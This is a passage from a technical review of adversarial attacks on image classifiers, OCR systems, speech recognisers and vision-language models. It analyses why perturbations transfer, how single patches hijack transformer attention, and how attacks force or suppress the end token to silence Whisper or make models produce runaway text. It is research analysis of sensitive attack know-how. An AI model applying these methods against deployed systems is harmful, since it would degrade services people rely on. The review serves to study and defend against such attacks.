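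The figure of 0.0015 applies if gradients spread over the whole image, but on a line of handwriting they may concentrate near the ink. If only a twentieth of the values mattered, random directions would have a typical cosine of about 0.0067, still far below 0.1.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar result for attacks on classifiers and tested it on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. It identified three factors: the size of the target's gradient, that gradient's alignment with the source's, and how irregular the source model's loss is. The first two are in the formula above. The third matters because an iterative attack on an irregular loss surface can settle on a peak that would not exist if the same kind of model had been trained on different data. Simpler source models have smoother losses, so attacks computed on them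 usually transfer better.

Transfer experiments are harder to interpret when the target model has steep gradients. Almost any perturbation can easily fool such a model, so attacks may transfer to it well even if it shares few features with the source. Comparing the transferred attack with a white-box attack and with random noise of equal size would help separate the effect of steep gradients from that of shared features.

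An experiment on vision transformers shows that model-specific detail can make attacks transfer less well. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed gradients as if the attention weights were constants, so that the perturbation could not exploit changes in attention. The attack success rate on other models rose from 29.92% to 42.47%. Wei and colleagues concluded that attention is highly specific to each model and that perturbations aimed at the remaining feature representations transfer better. Ignoring part of the gradient might also have helped by making the source model's loss smoother, in line with the third factor that Demontis and colleagues identified.

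### Why few targeted attacks transfer

The shared-features explanation seems to predict much more transfer than actually occurs. If two models used the same features, an image that one misclassifies as an ostrich should lead the other to classify it as an ostrich too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that this rarely happens on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Untargeted attacks transferred between their models, but only a few targeted ones did, and the gradients of different models were orthogonal. Even untargeted attacks can transfer poorly. Wang and colleagues measured a 7.5% success rate from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer.

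Models can share a feature without sharing most of their gradient. If the source and target gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.1, they are 84 degrees apart, which is nearly orthogonal. A perturbation along the source's gradient then has 99% of its squared length in directions that leave the target's loss unchanged to first order. Those directions can still raise the scores of some wrong answers and lower others, so the small shared part may be enough for some wrong answer to outscore the correct one, but too little to make the attacker's chosen answer score highest.

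If different models share weaknesses because they learn the same features, attacking several models at once should make the attack transfer better, because effects specific to each model would partly cancel while the shared effects add up. Liu and colleagues computed perturbations against groups of models, and a large portion of the targeted examples then transferred. Some also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service whose model, training data and labels they did not know.

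A simple calculation gives an idea of the gain. Suppose each model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a common part plus an individual part, with all the individual parts at right angles to each other. If the cosine between any two models is 0.1, the cosine between the average gradient of k models and the gradient of a new one is

0.1 / √(0.1 + 0.9/k)

This value is 0.1 with one source model, 0.19 with five, and approaches 0.32 with very many. Using five sources instead of one nearly doubles the damage to the new model, although no pair of models has become more alike.

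This preserves the explanation but weakens it, because the theory doesn't specify how large the common part should be. The theory can predict that attacks will transfer better to one model than to another, as in the experiment with five architectures, but the actual level of transfer must be measured.

### Whether larger models learn more of the same features

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that the internal representations of AI models are converging. As vision models and language models grow, the distances they assign between the same items become more similar. The hypothesis is that the models are all approaching one statistical model of reality. If the features they share include fragile ones, attacks should transfer better between two large models than between two small ones, even when the models learned from different data. A large TrOCR and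 a large vision-language model would then share more weaknesses than smaller versions of the same two designs.

Researchers disputed the evidence for convergence in 2026. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected similarity scores for chance, because larger models can score higher without being more alike. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared after this correction. Larger models still agreed more on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove the overall trend when applied to the highest score across many layers, and they consider the question open.

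Two models that group clean images in the same way may still respond differently to a perturbation, because it moves an image in a direction in which natural images seldom vary. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) looked for a direct link between similarity and transfer among convolutional classifiers. A decision tree predicted the success of transferred Carlini-Wagner and black-box attacks with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. The networks' similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, so there was little variation from which to learn a general rule.

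### Superposition as a rival explanation

A different account puts the fragility in the way a network stores features. Networks can represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length 1, the network reads the strength of feature j as

aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

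The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because most features are absent from any one image, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them together. For example, a hundred features, each with a strength of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.05, add 0.5 to the reading of feature j. These features don't have to be fragile or related to j.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks with controllable overlap between features. Each input contained separate evidence for several classes, and the network had to identify the class with the most evidence after passing the input through a narrow layer. When that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked, and PGD found almost exactly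 the perturbations predicted from the overlaps.

Transfer between these networks depended on correlations in the training data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of inputs raised the figure to 33%. Correlations across all classes forced nearly the same arrangement on every network and raised it to 98%. Since all the networks had to represent the same classes, transfer in this setting required them to overlap their features in the same way, not just to learn the same features. This could explain why attacks transfer less than shared features alone would suggest.

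Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classification. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had ten (0.16). The two-dimensional version classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, so the effect was strongest in a model that few people would use. A similar effect appeared without the narrow layer when strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the network use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

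In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) consider whether superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their small networks were more vulnerable when they had more superposition, and training on adversarial examples reduced both. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images. They also reinterpret the mislabelled-image experiment, arguing that a new classifier can learn from the perturbations because they contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, not because the data contains fragile patterns.

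If a network had room to keep all its features apart, attacks based on interference would stop working, but attacks on fragile patterns in the data would still work. Gorton and Lewis could not use this difference to test the two accounts because they had no way to control superposition in a full-sized model.

The accounts also make different predictions about whether attacks transfer from TrOCR to a CRNN. A text decoder has to fit a large vocabulary into far fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model that scores more than 128,000 tokens from vectors of 4,096 numbers. A CRNN scores only the characters of its alphabet and a blank, so its output layer requires much less overlap. If interference at the output causes most of TrOCR's errors, attacks should transfer poorly to a CRNN even when both models have learned from the same handwriting. If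 fragile patterns in the handwriting cause most of the errors, the difference in output layers should matter much less.

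## The case that attention gives transformer encoders a common weakness

Architecture could also explain why models share weaknesses. If it does, TrOCR should share more weaknesses with other transformers than with a CRNN, even if those transformers were trained on photographs. These transformers divide an image into a grid of patches, and self-attention can carry a change in one patch to all the others in the first layer. In a convolutional network, such a change spreads slowly from layer to layer. An attacker who controls one patch may therefore be able to disrupt what a transformer encoder computes for every patch, and the same method should work on any encoder with this kind of attention.

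### How one patch can dominate

The weight that patch i gives to patch j comes from a softmax over the scores qᵢ · kⱼ / √d. Softmax weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so one fairly high score can outweigh hundreds of low ones. Take an encoder with TrOCR's 576 patches and, for simplicity, queries and keys of four numbers each, so √d = 2. Suppose every query starts with 4 and all scores on the clean image are zero. Each patch then gives all 576 patches the same weight, 1/576. If an attacker alters one patch so that its key becomes (k, 0, 0, 0), all 576 queries give it a score of 4k/2 = 2k, and its weight rises to exp(2k) / (exp(2k) + 575).

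| First number of the altered key, k | Score | Weight the altered patch receives from every patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17% |
| 3 | 6 | 41% |
| 4 | 8 | 84% |
| 5 | 10 | 97% |

At k = 5, the attention output for every patch is almost entirely the altered patch's value vector, which the attacker also influences. The encoder adds this output to each patch's existing vector, so the original content remains, but every patch receives nearly the same addition instead of information about its surroundings. Researchers call this attention hijacking.

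The example works because all the queries have the same first number. If half of them had −4 there, the altered key would capture one half and repel the other. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) simulated an attention layer to find when one key can capture nearly all queries. The attacker needed a smaller change when the vectors had more dimensions, when the query and key matrices had larger weights, and when the average input was further from zero. An average far from zero separates the queries and the keys into two distant clusters, so a key that moves towards the queries gets closer to all of them.

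Training seems to create some of these conditions. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, which indicates how strongly a layer can amplify a change. In the first layer of an untrained ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, it was 0.8. After training, it was 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, a larger relative of the encoder in the smallest TrOCR.

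### No global limit on sensitivity

A function f is Lipschitz if some constant K limits how fast its output can change, whatever the inputs:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

For a convolutional network with common activation functions, multiplying the norms of the layers gives such a K. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that dot-product self-attention has no such K when its inputs are unbounded.

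Suppose, for example, that each input is a single number and serves as its own value, and that the score between two inputs is their product. Let many inputs equal R, equally many equal −R, and one equal 0. The input at 0 has a score of zero with all the others, so its output is their average, 0. If it moves to a small number t, its output becomes approximately R · tanh(tR). With t = 0.01, the output is about 1 when R is 10 and about 76 when R is 100. Near zero, the output changes about R² times as fast as the input, and R can be arbitrarily large, so no K is large enough.

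Real encoders receive bounded inputs, because pixel values have a fixed range and normalisation layers limit the vectors inside the network. Kim and colleagues note that attention's Lipschitz constant is finite when inputs are bounded, though it depends on their range. Castin, Ablin and Peyré found in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) that for such inputs the constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Going from the 196 patches of a typical image classifier to TrOCR's 576 would therefore raise this upper limit by a factor of about 1.7.

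The theorem is consistent with a weakness in attention but is poor evidence of one. It describes the worst case over all inputs, and convolutional networks have a finite constant, yet an attacker with their weights can also fool them almost every time.

### What the patch grid exposes

An altered square that lines up with the grid fills exactly one patch, so the attacker controls all the pixels behind one key and one value. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, altered one patch of a photograph to fool a model and then moved the altered square within the same photograph. The moved square fooled DeiT-tiny on 28% to 29% of images when it shifted by 16 pixels, exactly one patch, but on less than 3% when it shifted by a single pixel. On ResNet-18, a convolutional network, it succeeded less than 1% of the time in both cases.

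Position embeddings, the vectors that encode each patch's location, should make the square less effective after such a move, because it produces a different key in a new place. On DeiT-small, the square succeeded 61.5% of the time in its original place and about 8% of the time one patch away. The new position vector may explain some of that drop, but the square also covered a different part of the photograph, and the experiment did not separate the two effects. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) describes vision transformers that learned useful but non-robust features when trained on photographs with shuffled or rotated patches. This is indirect evidence that some of the fragile patterns transformers use may lie inside individual patches, regardless of their arrangement.

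TrOCR's resizing would make it hard to line up a printed attack with the patch grid. If a scanned line measures 1,536 × 96 pixels, each patch covers a strip 64 pixels wide and 4 pixels high, and a slightly different crop shifts or stretches the whole grid. But an attacker does not strictly need alignment. When Gu and colleagues computed the altered square for a random position that could straddle several patches, it fooled DeiT-small 47.9% of the time.

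### Experiments with one altered patch

Three early studies, from 2021 and 2022, compared transformers with convolutional networks under this kind of attack. The attacker could set the pixels in one 16 × 16 patch to any value, so the change was visible but covered only 0.5% of the photograph.

| Study | Measure | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Accuracy before and after the attack | ViT-B: 85.0% to 0.1% | ResNet-50: 80.6% to 49.0% |
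| Fu and colleagues | Accuracy before and after the attack | DeiT-S: 79.5% to 6.3% | ResNet-50: 76.2% to 24.0% |
| Gu and colleagues | Attack success rate | DeiT-small: 61.5% | ResNet-50: 30.6% |

Lovisotto and colleagues placed the adversarial patch in a corner. Moving it to the centre reduced ResNet-50's accuracy further, to 31.1%, but made little difference to the transformers. The researchers also found that ordinary gradient attacks make little use of the attention weights. When the softmax gives most of the weight to a few image patches, small changes in the attention scores barely affect its output, so the gradient through the weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. Their attack therefore includes a term that raises the scores before the softmax.

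How much this term adds depends on the model. The attack had already cut ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1% without it. At TrOCR's input size of 384 × 384 pixels, adding the term cut ViT-B's accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%, but DeiT-B's only from 41.7% to 39.8%. In the centre of the image, it weakened the attack on DeiT-B. The clearest gain was on DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. In a test of only 100 images on a ResNet-101 version of DETR, a patch computed only to attract attention reduced the detection score from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100, while a patch computed from the detector's output reduced it to 31.8.

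*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacked the patch that received the most attention in the encoder's fifth layer. Selecting the patch by attention mattered little for DeiT-S, whose accuracy fell to 7.4% even with a randomly chosen patch. The difference between architectures also nearly disappeared in larger models when the attack used only the classification loss, with DeiT-B keeping 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-152 keeping 22.6%. Adding an attention term to the loss lowered DeiT-B's accuracy to 19.0%. A successful patch attack on a transformer therefore does not prove that hijacked attention caused the errors.

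The best evidence that attention matters comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained each transformer and its convolutional counterpart in the same way and also tested other designs. Mixer uses the same kind of patches as a vision transformer but has no attention, and the attack fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that applies attention within local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks.

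Dividing the attention scores by a temperature above 1 before the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly, also made DeiT harder to fool. In the numerical example above, a temperature of 2 would reduce the altered patch's weight from 97% to about 21%. But uneven weights have an advantage, because they let the transformer give less weight to damaged patches. When ordinary corruption, such as noise, damaged 160 of the 196 patches, DeiT-small misclassified 22.1% of images, compared with 43.4% for ResNet-50.

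### Small changes across the whole image

The perturbations that fooled TrOCR were tiny changes spread across the whole line, very unlike these patches. Fu and colleagues found that which of the two architectures was more accurate under attack depended on whether the altered pixels were concentrated or spread out. When they altered 0.5% of the pixels, all in one patch, DeiT-S kept 7.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. When they spread the same number of altered pixels over the image, DeiT-S kept 3.6% and ResNet-50 kept 0.2%.

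Which model was more robust also depended on the strength of the change. With one altered patch and a limit of 8/255 per pixel, DeiT-S classified 66.8% of images correctly and ResNet-50 51.2%. At 128/255, ResNet-50 did better, with 24.6% correct against 14.5% for DeiT-S. Training may explain some of this, because Fu and colleagues used publicly released models with different training recipes. When Gu and colleagues matched the recipes and used the same 8/255 limit, DeiT-small was slightly easier to fool, at 4.1% against 2.9%.

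The attention maps that Fu and colleagues examined barely changed under PGD attacks that could alter every pixel in the image by at most 0.003. Beerens and Higham's perturbations of TrOCR were of a similar size, and none of their attacks targeted attention, so attention hijacking is unlikely to explain their results. Running the altered image through TrOCR's encoder with the attention weights from the clean image would test this. If the errors remained, the perturbation must have caused them through the value vectors or the other layers.

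### Attacks on attention since 2025

More recent work shows that small perturbations can disrupt attention when an attack targets it directly. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) computed perturbations that made the attention weights in an encoder's last layer as different as possible from the clean ones. With a limit of 2/255 per pixel, this attack succeeded on 83.5% to 86.4% of images across three vision transformers. Attention was an effective target but not the weakest point, since PGD aimed at the classification succeeded on more than 99% of images and an attack on the encoder's final output vectors succeeded on at least 96.5%.

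Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, obtained a stronger result on object detectors. They chose a corrupted pattern for the attention scores, such as making all scores equal or reversing their order, and used PGD to push the scores towards it. With changes of up to 8/255, a DETR detector's detection score fell from 42.1 to 0.97, about a quarter of the score after the best earlier attack. All four patterns they tried brought it below 3. The attack also worked on DINO, a detector in which each query reads only a few selected points, so no single patch can capture every query.

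Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the structure of attention. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate attention. The perturbation has to pass through the detector's earlier layers to change the attention scores, and it probably alters the content of the image's vectors on the way. The detector may fail because of that altered content as well as the altered attention weights.

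Attacks also target attention in vision-language models. *VIP* (2025) describes how to block information from chosen parts of an image by attacking the vision encoder's attention maps. In *Attention Hijacking* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues steer attention in the language model that writes the answer.

Current encoders remain vulnerable to adversarial patches. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a patch attack from convolutional detectors to four encoders that they had fine-tuned to recognise whether an image contains a person. All four were ViT-B/16 models, a common type of vision transformer. The attack success rate was 99.97% on the original DINO encoder (unrelated to the detector of that name), 65.2% on the newer DINOv3, and 66.4% and 40.0% on two versions of Google's ViT. This range among similar architectures suggests that pretraining strongly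 affects vulnerability. The patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, so they may sometimes have succeeded simply by hiding the person.

High attention to one patch can be normal. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that vision transformers naturally give some background patches, often near the edge of the image, far more attention than others. Some encoders now include register tokens, extra inputs that receive this attention instead, so the effect moves but doesn't disappear. A patch that receives a lot of attention does little harm if its value vector carries little information, so an attack that hijacks attention needs a harmful value as well as a key that draws attention. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) proposes extra tokens trained to resist attacks.

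### Do matched recipes remove the difference?

Early comparisons often gave transformers more training data or stronger image augmentation than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared DeiT-S and ResNet-50 at almost equal accuracy (76.8% and 76.9%). A strong combination of attacks with a limit of 4/255 reduced both models' accuracy to zero. After they trained both models on attacked images, DeiT-S kept 40.3% accuracy under PGD and ResNet-50 kept 32.3%. ResNet-50 also reached 40.3% when they replaced its activation function with the smoother one that transformers use.

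Training also explained a difference in resistance to patches. Bai and colleagues covered up to 10% of each image with patches made from a fixed collection of textures. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, the reverse of their ranking in the single-patch experiments. Training ResNet-50 with two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods, one of which pastes pieces of one photograph into another, raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

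Small design choices can matter as much as the choice between attention and convolution. When Gu and colleagues added group normalisation to a ResNet-18 that already used weight standardisation, the success rate of a patch attack rose from 51.3% to 71.1%. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built convolutional networks with patch-based input and larger filters. These networks matched or beat transformers on unusual images, but the comparison covered natural variation, not attacks.

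These results undermine general claims that one architecture is more robust than the other, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about attention hijacking. Bai and colleagues did not design their texture patches to attract attention, whereas Gu and colleagues optimised each pixel of their patches and still found a twofold difference after matching the recipes. Gu and colleagues' results with Mixer and Swin also point to global attention as the cause. The difference seems real for strong, concentrated changes, but there is little sign of it for the faint, widespread changes that Beerens and Higham made to handwriting.

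### A common method without a common image

Even if global attention makes every transformer vulnerable to patches, each model may need a different patch. To draw attention, a patch has to alter a key so that it points towards the queries, and that direction depends on the model's weights. The same pixels may therefore not produce the right key in two separately trained encoders, even if both have tightly clustered queries.

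Gu and colleagues tested this by trying patches made for one model on others. No combination of source and target had an attack success rate above 2.2%. Between DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, the rates were 1.8% in one direction and 0.13% in the other, even though the two models have the same design and were trained on the same photographs. The method therefore worked very well across models when a new patch was optimised for each, but existing patches rarely worked on another model. Cools and colleagues describe their results as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they too optimised a new patch for each encoder.

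The architectural explanation could still be right despite Gu and colleagues' results, because they optimised each patch for one photograph and one model over 10,000 steps, so it may have fitted that model's peculiarities. Patches computed on several encoders at once might transfer better, as whole-image perturbations do. However, Wei and colleagues' results suggest that attention is one of the more model-specific parts to attack.

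Some attacks on attention do transfer. Jayasundara and colleagues report that their perturbations transferred between DETR and DINO in both directions, and did so better than perturbations from earlier attacks. But the versions of both detectors they used process the image with a ResNet-50 before the transformer, so that convolutional network could account for some or all of the transfer. A fairer test of attention would use two detectors with unrelated networks before their transformers.

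Silva and colleagues could use a single perturbation against image classification, captioning and depth estimation systems that shared the same encoder. Their attack needed no knowledge of the task because the encoder passed the damaged vectors to whatever came after it. This depended on the systems' encoders having identical weights, and sharing only the attention formula would not be enough.

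## How text-generating decoders fail under attack

An attack on an encoder distorts the vectors that describe an image or a sound. A classifier uses those vectors to choose a single label, so the worst result is one wrong label. A decoder that writes token by token uses them at every step, along with the text so far, so one wrong token can lead to others. When the vectors provide only weak evidence, the language patterns the decoder has learned can lead it to produce fluent but wrong text. The output can also stop too soon or run on far too long. Captioning models, speech recognisers and document readers often write text this way, so they may share these failures even if their encoders have nothing in common.

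### How one wrong token affects later ones

During training, a decoder usually predicts each token from the correct preceding text. Under attack, some of the preceding tokens may be wrong, so the decoder has to continue from a context that was rare in training. Suppose an attack makes the decoder read "injure" as "insure" in the robot sentence. The rest of the line may still clearly show "human being", but after "A robot may not insure a", words such as "house" become more likely.

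The damage depends on how quickly the decoder recovers from an error. Suppose each of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of starting an error. If errors do not spread, 99% of the text is right on average. If the decoder never recovers from its first error, only about 63% is right. Real decoders fall in between, because they can attend to the image at every step. A CRNN does not spread errors this way because it does not use its output characters to predict later ones.

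Attacks on output length provide indirect evidence that context matters. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried to make models write long image descriptions by lowering the probability of the end token, which stops the output. They argue that this is hard to do while the earlier tokens stay the same, because the same text leads to the same ending. They therefore added two terms to the attack, one to make each choice of token less certain and one to make the decoder's internal vectors more varied. On BLIP-2, a vision-language model, suppressing the end token alone lengthened descriptions from about 9 tokens to 119. Neither added term acts on the end token directly, but the first alone produced 140 tokens and the second alone produced 104. All three terms together produced 227 tokens.

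### Fluent text from weak evidence

A decoder's choice between two words depends on how well each fits the image and how likely each is in context. In a simplified model, these are two ratios that multiply. Suppose the correct word fits the image 1,000 times as well as another word, but the other word is 50 times as likely in context. The correct word is then 20 times as likely overall. If an attack reduces the image ratio from 1,000 to 10, the other word becomes 5 times as likely, even though the correct word still fits the image better. Real decoders do not compute the two ratios separately, but the example shows why an attack can get a word replaced without hiding it, and why the replacement often makes sense in context.

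In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much DeepSeek-OCR depends on language by replacing the words on English pages with random strings of letters. In the mode that compresses the page most, precision fell from 88.0% to 19.8%. In the least compressed of the three modes tested, it fell from 97.9% to 61.7%, so the model seems to rely more on language when it has less visual detail. The model often turned scrambled words into real ones, such as "ayreadl" into "already" and "eepetadr" into "expected".

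Other models that convert page images directly to text lost 40 to 60 percentage points on the random strings, while PaddleOCR-v5, which separates visual recognition from language, lost only 4.9. Random strings break into more tokens than English words, so longer outputs may explain some of the difference.

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Scrambling letters in the displayed text raised the CER of five vision-language models by 10.6 to 42.5 percentage points. It raised the CER of Tesseract and Kraken, two older recognisers that combine convolutional and recurrent layers, by 2.5 to 6.1 points.

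However, a decoder can make a fluent mistake even when it uses the image. Karamolegkou's group compared each token's probability with and without the image. In olmOCR-2-7B, wrong but fluent Greek words depended less on the image than confusions between similar letters did, while in Qwen3-VL-8B they depended more on it. Similar errors in two models are therefore weak evidence of a common cause.

These experiments changed the text on the page rather than adding an adversarial perturbation. Ordinary image damage can have a similar effect. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) reports that models rely too much on language when documents are blurred or low in contrast. There is less evidence from attacks. TrOCR produced some plausible misreadings under small perturbations, and Sun and colleagues list plausible substitutions among the errors they caused in DeepSeek-OCR.

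### Forcing the end token

A decoder stops when it chooses the end token, so an attacker can make it output nothing by making that token rank first at the first step. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this to Whisper, a family of speech recognisers with transformer encoders and decoders. They used each model's gradients to compute a 0.64-second sound, quieter than normal speech and probably similar to static. When they placed this sound before a recording, Whisper usually produced an empty transcript.

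Eight Whisper models were each attacked with one sound computed for that model, then tested on audiobook recordings that had not been used to compute it. The sounds made the models output no text for 97.8% to 99.7% of the recordings and cut the average transcript from about 18 words to less than one. Random audio of the same length had no effect.

The same sounds also worked on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short recordings by volunteers, with success rates of 92.4% to 100%. They were less reliable when Whisper translated speech into English instead of transcribing it. They silenced at least 94.2% of recordings in French, German, Russian and Korean on the smallest multilingual model, but between 10.5% and 50.7% on the largest one tested. Only the recordings or the task changed in these tests, not the model's weights, though Raina and colleagues call the results transfer. A sound computed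 for one size of Whisper silenced no recordings on another size.

The attack failed mostly on long recordings, whose normal transcripts averaged between 31 and 79 words. Even when it failed, it usually removed some words, but it seldom replaced them. In the smallest multilingual model, when the attack worked, the choice of the first token was about 170 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech, but when it failed, the speech had more influence. The sound therefore seems to work by outweighing the speech, not by making it harder to understand.

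### Suppressing the end token

An attacker can also keep the end token from appearing. If a decoder samples its tokens and the end token has a 10% probability at every step, the output averages 10 tokens. At 1%, it averages 100. A decoder that always takes the highest-ranked token stops only when the end token ranks first, so the attacker only has to keep some other token, no matter which, ranked above it.

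*NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) tested this on four captioning models, which describe photographs in a sentence. The attack lowers the score of the end token and of the tokens the model would otherwise have chosen. It increased the number of decoding steps by up to 484%. The models had a limit of 60 tokens, so a caption that normally takes ten steps could grow by at most 500%. PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks aimed at accuracy added at most 87% and in some tests shortened the captions. In the L2 tests, the PGD perturbations were more than eight times as large as those of NICGSlowDown, so even a large perturbation that makes a caption wrong does not necessarily make it much longer.

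All four models had convolutional encoders and recurrent decoders with attention. The weakness can therefore occur without a transformer, as long as the decoder determines when its output ends.

Gao and colleagues later reran NICGSlowDown on four vision-language models and compared it with their own attack, Verbose Images. Both attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps, and the models could generate up to 512 tokens. The table shows the average length, in tokens, of the models' descriptions of 1,000 photographs from the MS-COCO dataset.

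| Model | Clean image | NICGSlowDown | Verbose Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 179.4 | 318.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 103.5 | 226.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 93.7 | 140.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 232.8 | 321.4 |

Verbose Images made the descriptions 7.87 times as long on average, ranging from 2.2 times for InstructBLIP to 32 times for BLIP. Random noise of the same size made almost no difference. The longer descriptions were also less accurate. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose from 11–24% on clean images to 47–80% under attack. A decoder that has to keep writing after it has described everything in the image probably adds what usually appears in such descriptions.

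Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, found that the end token is much more likely after punctuation than after words such as adjectives in all four vision-language models they examined. Their attack concentrates on the points where the text would naturally end and also shrinks the decoder's internal vectors, which encourages repetition. Verbose Images does nearly the opposite to those vectors, making them more varied, yet both attacks produce long text.

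On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LingoLoop increased the average description from 67 tokens to 1,020, just below the limit of 1,024. When the researchers raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens, images they had prepared under a limit of 2,048 produced descriptions averaging more than 23,000 tokens, up to 367 times the normal length. On InternVL3-8B, the average reached only 554 tokens under the limit of 1,024.

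Long output and repetition are separate problems. When the researchers prohibited Qwen2.5-VL-3B from using any pair of tokens twice, it could no longer repeat a phrase, but the attacked images still made it produce the full 1,024 tokens. The model could still name the Pacific when asked which ocean is the largest, a question unrelated to the image, but its answers grew from 18 tokens to 158 on average. In such cases the attack mainly damages the model's ability to stop generating and leaves some of its knowledge intact.

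### The loop in DeepSeek-OCR

Sun and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-OCR without targeting the end token. With access only to the returned text, they changed the page slightly in random directions and measured how much the text changed each time. From these differences they estimated which pixel changes would alter the text most. This took up to 181 queries per page.

On the demonstration page whose output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411, the model repeated a phrase about children in a classroom, then output parts of its own instructions and layout markers. The attack measures similarity between two texts a and b as

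similarity = 2M / (length of a + length of b)

where M is the number of characters in matching passages. Because the second text was so much longer, the similarity could not have exceeded 0.44 even if the output had contained the whole original page. The actual value, 0.0571, corresponds to about 1,000 matching characters, or 13% of the original. The loop therefore replaced most of the page and did not just add text to the end of it.

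The attack did not meet the success threshold on any of the nine pilot pages, and targeted runs also failed. On another demonstration page, the requested phrase never appeared, but the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151. Targeted attacks on Chinese pages did not change the output. The study therefore shows that severe failures can happen, but it does not establish how often they do.

It is also unclear how much the optimisation contributed to the loop. Sun and colleagues had not yet run their planned comparisons with random noise, blur and stronger image compression, or repeated the query with the clean page. These checks matter because document readers can loop without any attack. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) describes overlong and looping outputs on unfamiliar inputs and adds training penalties to suppress them. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and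 Document-Aware Training* (2026) links repetition to fragile decoding of tables and lists, too little variety in training layouts, and unstable training on long pages.

Once a loop begins, it can sustain itself. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes a state in which one token or phrase dominates the probabilities, and each repetition reinforces it. An attacker may therefore only need to make a page unfamiliar enough to start a loop. Page length is a less likely cause. Liang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-OCR breaks down at around 8,000 to 10,500 tokens of text, whereas 7,775 characters of English are roughly 2,000 tokens.

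### Shared failure, method transfer or example transfer?

Decoders that write token by token may share a tendency to produce runaway text. It occurred in TrOCR, DeepSeek-OCR, recurrent captioning models and several vision-language models. The clearest comparison with other designs comes from ordinary scans, where Karamolegkou and colleagues found repetition in up to 1.5% of a vision-language model's outputs for Arabic lines, but never in those of Tesseract or Kraken. They suggest that the older recognisers avoid it because the task limits the length of their output more tightly.

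But the errors in output length differed in direction and size. Whisper stopped too early, while the captioning models went on too long. TrOCR produced a lot of surplus text under FGSM, which does not target the end token, whereas ordinary attacks on captioning models lengthened the output much less. One possible reason is that captions have a typical length whatever the picture shows, while a text-recognition model needs the image to determine how much text is left. If so, losing information from the image would affect output length more in a text-recognition model than in a captioning model.

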